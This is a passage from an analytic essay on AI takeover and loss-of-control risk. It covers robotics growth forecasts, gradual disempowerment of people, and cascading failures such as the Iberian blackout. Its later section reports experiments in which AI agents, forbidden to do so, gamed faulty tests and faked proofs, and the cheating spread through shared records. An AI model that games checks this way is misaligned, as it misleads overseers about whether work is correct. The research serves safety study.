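Other writers expect faster growth. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the economy could double about every month, since factories can already double their physical capital in weeks or months. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set. Growing a thousandfold requires about ten doublings, which would take ten years on Binder's estimate, about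 ten months on Hanson's, and ten weeks if output doubled weekly.

Binder's estimate is the easiest of these to check because it uses public tables, and it is cautious in assuming no new technology. But the tables describe whole industries, so the estimate assumes closure and would not show whether the lack of one specialized lens or bearing could stop growth.

Binder's results do bear on Lee's worry about durability. He found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, since they make up a small part of total output. A robot that wears out ten times sooner costs about ten times as much per hour of work. So if robots normally last five years, growth would hardly slow if they lasted only six months, though robots that lasted a week would not be viable.

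Some people who worry about AI takeover have suggested limiting the number or abilities of robots, which would keep an AI dependent on people for longer. Binder thinks such limits would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours, so some government would allow them.

### Machines that grow

AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines. These machines could copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do, using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

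This route is attractive because living things already have repair and closure. A cut finger heals, and a bacterium makes all its own parts from simple ingredients without a worldwide supply chain. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same subject as Binder's, notes that fruit flies can double their total weight every one to three days. The reader suggests that an AI could breed similar small creatures, merge them into large biological robots through something like metamorphosis, and use those robots to build ordinary factories and mines.

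Nobody has made anything close to this, and a swarm of insects would not by itself provide a replacement for an AI chip. Lee doesn't rule the route out, but he thinks it may require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares it to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are far from building a machine that can fly as efficiently as a bird and land on a branch. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: people working under AI direction, then machines that reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. Cotra, by contrast, thinks biological technology might come before self-sufficient robots.

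Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent new technology. That is a fair reason not to ignore the route, but it is very hard to test, because sales figures and robot trials would give no warning of it. Anyone who argues that AI will soon stop needing people should therefore say how much of the argument depends on this route. Cotra's ten-year forecast covers every route, so evidence about humanoid robots can test only part of the forecast.

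### What would change each side's mind

Near the end of their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers are making. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of chip and power production, she would move her forecast for robots later.

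Lee will watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He regards humanoids as the early warning, because a robot that can step into a person's job might take over all of it within a decade or so. He would see rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role, and a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they were not very good, as a sign that he was wrong.

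Humanoid production has since risen sharply, and GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score within two months. Both developments support Cotra's forecast, and the first is the sign that Lee named. But most of the new robots are performing, collecting data or standing in laboratories, so companies are not yet buying them mainly to replace workers. There is much less evidence on repair, since manufacturers publish sales figures more readily than breakdown records. Lee would have good reason to shorten his forecast if humanoids worked in factories for months at a time and other robots repaired them. Cotra would have good reason to lengthen hers if sales kept tripling but each robot still needed a human technician.

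## How people could lose influence as AI takes over their work

If robots ever repair power stations and staff chip factories, it will probably be because companies found them cheaper than people. This could happen without any AI system opposing anyone. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment therefore reject the dependence argument's last premise, that people lose control only if an AI system takes it from them. They think people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because those institutions stop needing them.

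Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that people could lose influence as AI takes over their work. They observe that large institutions serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that institutions depend on human work and thought, and so cannot let people fare too badly. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

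### Why institutions that need people tend to serve them

People's work gives them influence over the economy through the wages they spend. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs.

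States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. This need is weaker in countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments can do without much tax from ordinary citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the rich loyal. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a healthy democracy, so oil wealth does not inevitably lead to authoritarian rule. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

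Beliefs and customs have always spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of followers. This limit is loose, and many harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries, but it has worked against the most extreme ones.

### How replacement weakens each connection

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing over both work and decisions to AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that do not apply to software. Expecting automation adds to the pressure. A student who thinks AI will soon take over accounting has less reason to study it, and firms have less reason to train accountants, so fewer people can do the job when firms choose between people and AI.

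People may lose influence over their work before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let the AI's judgement replace their own, and the teams still win customers, important work could drift away from what people value. This wouldn't show up in employment statistics, because humans would still officially be doing the work.

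The economic loss could be relative or absolute. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows by 30% a year and households' wealth by 20%. After ten years households are six times as rich, but their share of all wealth has fallen by more than half. People might not object, or even notice. If the loss were absolute, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could not afford necessities. That would require much more to go wrong, including governments allowing it.

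A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. The civil servants and workers who defied Kapp in Berlin would have had much less effect if software had been doing their jobs. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become so complex that citizens need AI to understand them.

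Rival governments could agree to keep people in charge of their weapons, but they would struggle to check each other's compliance. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) count gradual disempowerment among the dangers of military AI. They point out that inspectors once used neutron measurements to tell a banned missile from a legal one that looked identical, and that nobody has a comparable test for AI.

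In culture, AI systems can already write, recommend and keep people company. If they also became an important audience, an ideology could spread among machines without needing healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is only weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

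### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence over another can work against people as easily as it can help them. People might hope to vote for a government that restrains companies, but companies can also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could do the same to protect their right to replace more of them.

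A remedy for one loss of influence can also cause another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on income from a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Similarly, a government given power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what its critics can say.

This is the most useful part of the argument because it explains why a good policy in one area may not be enough. But Kulveit and colleagues describe tendencies without estimating how strong they are, and some remedies would be more durable than others. For example, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. Politicians have cut the payments since 2016 but have not dared to abolish them.

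### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to train it to help them find out what is true. As systems trained on measurable goals take over, Christiano expects police forces to reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would fix these problems for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would have to hand that work to AI as well. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

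In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the result to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. People who wanted to reverse this would have nobody else to do the work, and the new workforce could stop them from trying.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition between companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, then automate their engineers' work, and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Critch calls this network the production web. The companies retire their workers on generous terms and sell excellent goods at very low prices, which makes them hard to sue. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are still serving people or merely appeasing them.

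Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in the third the banks automate to keep up with the companies. All three end the same way, because a company or country that holds back falls behind. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will probably get there even if one of them wanders off. So making one company's AI safe, or shutting down one company, might change very little.

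All three versions end with human extinction, as the companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. This step is the least convincing because the companies would need robots that could run everything without people, goals that ignored human survival, and facilities that people could not shut down. Under those conditions, the scenario is close to an ordinary AI takeover, except that nobody planned it.

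*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats what it calls erosion of control as a threat to national security and describes the whole process as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Businesses that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to those that accept it. Work then moves at a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies adopt AI too, because a force without it would be outmatched. Switching the systems off would become steadily more expensive.

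These writers differ over how badly AI would have to behave for people to lose influence. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems deceive people because deception scores well, and in Critch's, companies pursue goals that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked, because the users would be competing with each other.

### Dependence that does not last

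Companies save money by needing fewer engineers, so AI's need for human work may not be the lasting protection that the dependence argument assumes. Engineers can restrain AI only while someone needs them, and this protection could disappear without anyone defeating them. The incentive can be weak for obscure jobs, as Lee and others have pointed out, but almost everywhere it favors using less human work.

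Most people could also lose influence long before AI stops needing anyone. Data centres will still need line workers and chip technicians in the 2040s if Lee is right about robots, but they may not need many accountants, translators or civil servants. A few tens of millions of people would then hold the bargaining power that billions hold today, and they might use it to ask for higher pay for themselves.

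Any single step is hard to object to because each brings a visible benefit. *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as being able to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. The short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, but a loss of autonomy may go unnoticed until someone does act against you. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that regulators face a related difficulty, since this danger starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which is what people want from it. Most precautions therefore have to come later, in how society uses the technology.

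### How much leverage work provides

One way to measure human leverage is to ask how much output would disappear if people stopped working. Economists often describe production with a formula like this one:

Y = (0.9K^r + 0.1L^r)^(1/r)

Y is total output, K is the amount of machinery, including AI and robots, and L is the amount of human work. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are chosen here to describe a highly automated economy. The higher the exponent r, the more easily machinery can replace people. If K and L both equal 1, Y equals 1 whatever r is.

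Suppose everyone stops working, so that L falls to zero. If r is 0.5, output falls to 0.9 squared, or 0.81, a loss of 19%. If r is negative, output falls to zero, because L^r grows without limit as L shrinks towards zero, and raising a very large number to the negative power 1/r gives a number close to zero.

If workers' pay matches what an extra hour of work adds to output, they receive the same 10% of all income before a strike whether r is 0.5 or negative. So you can't tell from their pay whether a strike would be an inconvenience or a disaster.

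The same formula can be applied to Lee's point that a person may have to stay for the last 1% of a job. With weights of 0.99 for machines and 0.01 for people, a complete walkout still stops all output if r is negative, so a tiny share of the work can give people complete leverage if machines cannot do it. But if r rises only to 0.1, output falls by about 10%, and at 0.5 it falls by 2%. People who rely on the last 1% for their influence could lose most of it as soon as machines can do that work, even badly.

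A single value of r is a simplification, because replacing people takes time. In the first week of a strike, almost nobody can replace a grid crew. Two years later, the owners may have trained other people or bought robots. Essential workers therefore have the most leverage if they use it quickly.

People may not be able to tell from their wages that they are about to lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as machines take over tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. A shortage of electricians who can wire data centres would raise their pay while it lasted, but would also encourage someone to build a robot that could do the same work.

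### Refusing together

The calculation so far assumes everyone stops at once. The next table uses the original weights to show how much output the economy loses if only some people stop.

| Share of work withdrawn | Output lost if r = 0.5 | Output lost if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 13% | 47% |
| 99% | 17% | 91% |
| 100% | 19% | 100% |

Even where human work is essential, half the workforce could walk out and shrink the economy by only 9%. The formula treats all workers as interchangeable, so it understates the effect of a small group in critical jobs. A few hundred grid controllers who refused to work could cause far more damage than the first row suggests. Other workers would have little effect unless many more people refused with them.

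A successful strike also makes it more tempting for strikers to return to work. When r is −1 and 99% of the work has stopped, an extra hour of work adds about 84 times as much output as it did before the strike, so employers could afford to offer huge wages to anyone who came back. If one worker in ten returned, the loss of output would fall from 100% to 47%.

People can resist AI collectively. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had a union, an employer to bargain with and a clear demand. People would have much less to organise around under gradual disempowerment, because they would lose influence through thousands of separate business decisions, many of which also made their lives easier. A general strike against a coup has an obvious aim, but it is not clear what strikers would demand in response to changes such as cheaper accounting.

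### What the figures on pay and jobs show

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, one would expect labour's share of income to fall, and in the United States it is falling. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, an International Business Times report from December 2026, puts employee pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, so 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is not comparable with Kulveit and colleagues' 60%, which also counts part of what self-employed people earn. The American decline began well before AI could do office work, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

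The evidence on young workers is mixed. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but could not detect a fall in the total number employed.

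Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to Head Topics (2026), young Canadians had more trouble getting hired even in jobs that AI hardly touches, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible. If AI were replacing workers throughout the US economy, output per hour there should be rising unusually fast, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measured growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

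AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but even firm proof of this would be weak evidence that people are losing control. A graduate who cannot find a programming job loses income and some bargaining power but can still vote, and the country still relies on human soldiers, judges and line workers. A smaller share of income doesn't prove that workers have lost leverage either, since workers who receive 10% of income may be able to halt the economy by stopping work, or may barely slow it.

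Other measures would track people's influence more directly than wages do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how complex laws are becoming. These figures would be much harder to collect than wages, and companies would disagree about whether a decision counts as the AI's if a manager approves it without reading it.

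### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for showing society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. People are already protesting against AI with strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval that changes or stops AI development before such AI arrives.

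The Luddites are an awkward example because they lost. The British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, that a failed one can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The scenarios also include somewhat more conflict than he suggests. In Critch's third version, citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments do nothing because they find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

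Jedlička himself predicts that people whose living depends on AI would form a bloc to defend it. This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, because the technicians and engineers who could most easily stop AI systems would be among those with the most to gain financially from keeping them running. The people with the strongest grievances would be those whose work was no longer needed.

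His critique still makes a smooth, worldwide loss of influence look less likely. It also suggests that timing would matter a great deal, since a protest movement is much more likely to succeed while people who might join it still staff the police, the army and the power stations.

### Whether honest AI would prevent it

Another objection is that AI systems that truly served people would warn them about losing influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that honest, superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies if they were going to lose power. Only a few dozen people would need to agree to stop it, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about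 a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The notes also give reasons to doubt that handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims might achieve those aims better than they could. The handover would also be slow, so people would have time to understand and respond to it with AI's help.

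The same notes offer a possible reply, making the best case they can for the opposite view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models for different customers, many of whom prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Honest AI is also on sale, but people who have done well by giving AI more freedom deny that it is any more honest, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The AI systems need not seek power for this to happen, but they must be willing to mislead, so they are not perfectly aligned.

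People don't always act on accurate warnings. Governments have had good advice about climate change for decades and have acted on some of it, slowly, partly because each would bear the cost of its own emissions cuts while everyone shared the benefit. Similarly, an honest adviser could tell a company both that its whole industry was giving up too much control to AI and that the company would go bankrupt if it stopped alone. Honest advice could be enough for a small group of leaders who can make a deal. It is much less likely to be enough in a world of competing companies and countries, where the difficulty is getting everyone to act on it.

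### Whether owners and voters would keep control

People who no longer work could still own companies and vote. According to the notes, if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything. An investor can let AI manage a fortune without supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages might fall to little more than the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left.

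This is a good answer to the claim that wealth would automatically pass to AI, but it offers much less to most people, who own little and live on their pay. The notes acknowledge this and predict that economic power will become highly concentrated among a few people. Most people would then have lost their influence to other people rather than to machines, though the two outcomes might not feel very different to them.

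Even large owners might not keep control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In Christiano's essay, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their ownership. If courts and police were largely automated, owners' control would depend on whether the automated systems continued to enforce it.

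Votes have a similar weakness, because somebody has to carry out the result. But in countries where elections already work, voters would start from a strong position and could act early, for example by requiring human judges and officers or giving every citizen a stake in AI companies. Rentier states are a warning, but their governments never needed their citizens much, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an established democracy gradually stops needing its citizens.

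Some people doubt that losing influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), notes that industrialisation also reduced the power of the aristocracy, and that few people regret it. He is right that a group can lose relative power and still live well. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in a society that still needed human work, so their descendants could get jobs and vote like everyone else. If AI did all the work, people would have no such position to fall back on.

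*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, and notes that depending on AI need not lead to either. A country might let AI run its hospitals, banks and ministries for decades and still control them, if its voters could take the work back without more hardship than they could bear.

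## Accidents and cascading failures without a hostile AI

A country that lets AI run its hospitals, banks and power grid could also lose them by accident. The dependence argument does little to rule this out, because its fifth premise is only that an AI seeking lasting control will not destroy what it needs to survive. A malfunctioning AI has no such aim and could bring down the grid it runs on. It is harder to say whether people could recover afterwards, and the best evidence comes from large breakdowns that AI did not cause.

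### Complexity and tight coupling

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives the best-known account of such failures. One of its main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

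Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little spare time, stock or capacity to stop a fault from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that control systems that include AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

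Inevitable accidents can still be rare. Other researchers found that well-trained crews on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, which are also complex and fast, avoided serious accidents for years. Flying has become much safer even as airliners have become more complicated. Perrow's theory is better at explaining why accidents surprise people than at predicting how many will happen.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Companies are adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to already complex systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life. He doesn't expect most of them to be catastrophes. The scenarios he draws on would cost millions to billions of dollars, and he puts even the largest well below a national catastrophe.

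### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all electricity in what investigators called the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors rather than a single root cause.

The voltage on the Spanish grid had been fluctuating since about 10:30 that morning. Operators damped the swings by following a procedure agreed with France, but the procedure also raised the voltage. Equipment called shunt reactors could lower it again, but staff had disconnected some of these during the swings, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. By 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

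Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that. Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop the voltage from rising. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, the main lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

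Those first three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, or about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts that Spain lost in the end, according to Digital Substation. Portugal lost another 5,900. The rest of Europe was barely affected, partly because the lines to France disconnected.

Portugal had two power stations that could start without outside electricity. Both failed to start at first, then started at 16:11 and 17:26, which gave engineers two small grids to build on (ENTSO-E, 2025). Hydroelectric plants and lines to France and Morocco helped Spain recover, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). Portugal's main grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, had restored 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

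### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the update made the software read and the 20 the software supplied. Trying to read the missing input crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

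Several rounds of testing had missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked new updates also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike then released the update to everyone at once. A gradual release would probably have exposed the fault on a small number of machines.

The company withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but computers that were stuck restarting could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many were working again within hours. About 99% of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The faulty update was separate from the AI that CrowdStrike uses to detect attacks.

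The Spanish generators failed one after another, and each failure made the next more likely. The Windows computers all crashed because they ran the same software, not because one crash led to another.

### How AI could make such failures worse

Widely shared AI models could cause failures like CrowdStrike's. Suppose 100 electricity companies each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. On average, one company a day has a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in 13 million. But if all 100 companies use the same model and the same conditions trigger the fault in every copy, they all have it together on one day in a hundred. The average is still one fault a day, but this is far more dangerous because no company is left to help the others.

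AI could also make chain reactions worse. On the Spanish grid, ENTSO-E found that some generators changed their output so abruptly that it affected voltage much like switching equipment on or off. If one AI model managed thousands of batteries and solar farms, it might change their output all at once in response to the same forecast, even though each change made sense for the owner.

Finance has already had accidents like this. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push US share prices down by several per cent within minutes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns that more capable trading systems could react to one another in ways that make markets unstable for longer. However, simple automatic safeguards can work even when people are too slow to intervene. In 2010, a five-second automatic pause in trading in one important contract helped to stop the fall, and most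 prices recovered that afternoon.

Chin describes a highly efficient global supply chain in which a small disruption sets off a much larger collapse. For example, a port might close for a day, and every retailer's AI might order extra stock in case it closes again. The extra orders would cause a shortage, which would prompt still more orders. Companies that kept little spare stock would soon run out.

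In software, one AI system's mistake can become part of another's work. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that many copies of a model could go wrong together if they share an environment, such as a company's main code repository. It recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to share their weakness.

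Machines have long acted faster than people can respond, as they did on the Spanish grid. The devices that disconnect generators follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, but an AI agent may act just as fast in a way that nobody has tested.

### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

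1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The next table also gives the chance that the first failure causes no others, assuming that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R.

| R | Expected total failures | Chance that the first causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total number of failures only from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. So the effect of adding AI to a system depends heavily on how fragile the system already is. That fragility may be hard to judge from experience, because more than a third of first failures cause no others even when R is 0.99. If R reaches 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until something stops it or there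 is nothing left to fail.

The model holds R constant, whereas in Spain each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next more likely. It leaves out shared causes, so it cannot account for the CrowdStrike outage, in which millions of computers failed even though R was close to zero. It counts every failure as equally serious, and it leaves out boundaries, such as the lines to France, and people, who can isolate a fault or repair the damage. The model helps explain why cascades vary so much in size, but it cannot predict the next blackout.

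### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Bad behaviour can also spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it, and they were forbidden to get round the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

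When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At rates like these, one accepted cheat in a team of 16 whose members all read the shared record would lead to more than a dozen others, so R would be far above 1.

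Catching the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

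Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to always cheat, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share was kept to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

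Agents did not always keep cheating. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

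Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating can also start and spread without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

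The agents were trying to pass a test, so their cheating wasn't strictly a malfunction. But they weren't hostile to people, and nobody had planned for the cheating to spread. If companies used such agents to write software for power grids or hospitals, they could produce a lot of code that passed its tests but failed in use, as CrowdStrike's update did.

### Small harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Decisive risk comes from a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

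She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm":

1. AI-generated propaganda and fakes make it hard for people to agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. AI also helps small laboratories to design dangerous pathogens.
3. Governments watch their citizens constantly. People trust institutions less and become afraid to speak freely.
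4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, wealth is extremely concentrated, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. AI trading makes markets less stable.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts cause financial crashes and riots. Distrust hampers the response, and failures of AI systems spread to health care and communications.
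7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The cascade model helps explain why the early steps matter. If years of damage raised R from 0.6 to 0.95, the same initial failure would lead to 20 failures on average, up from 2.5.

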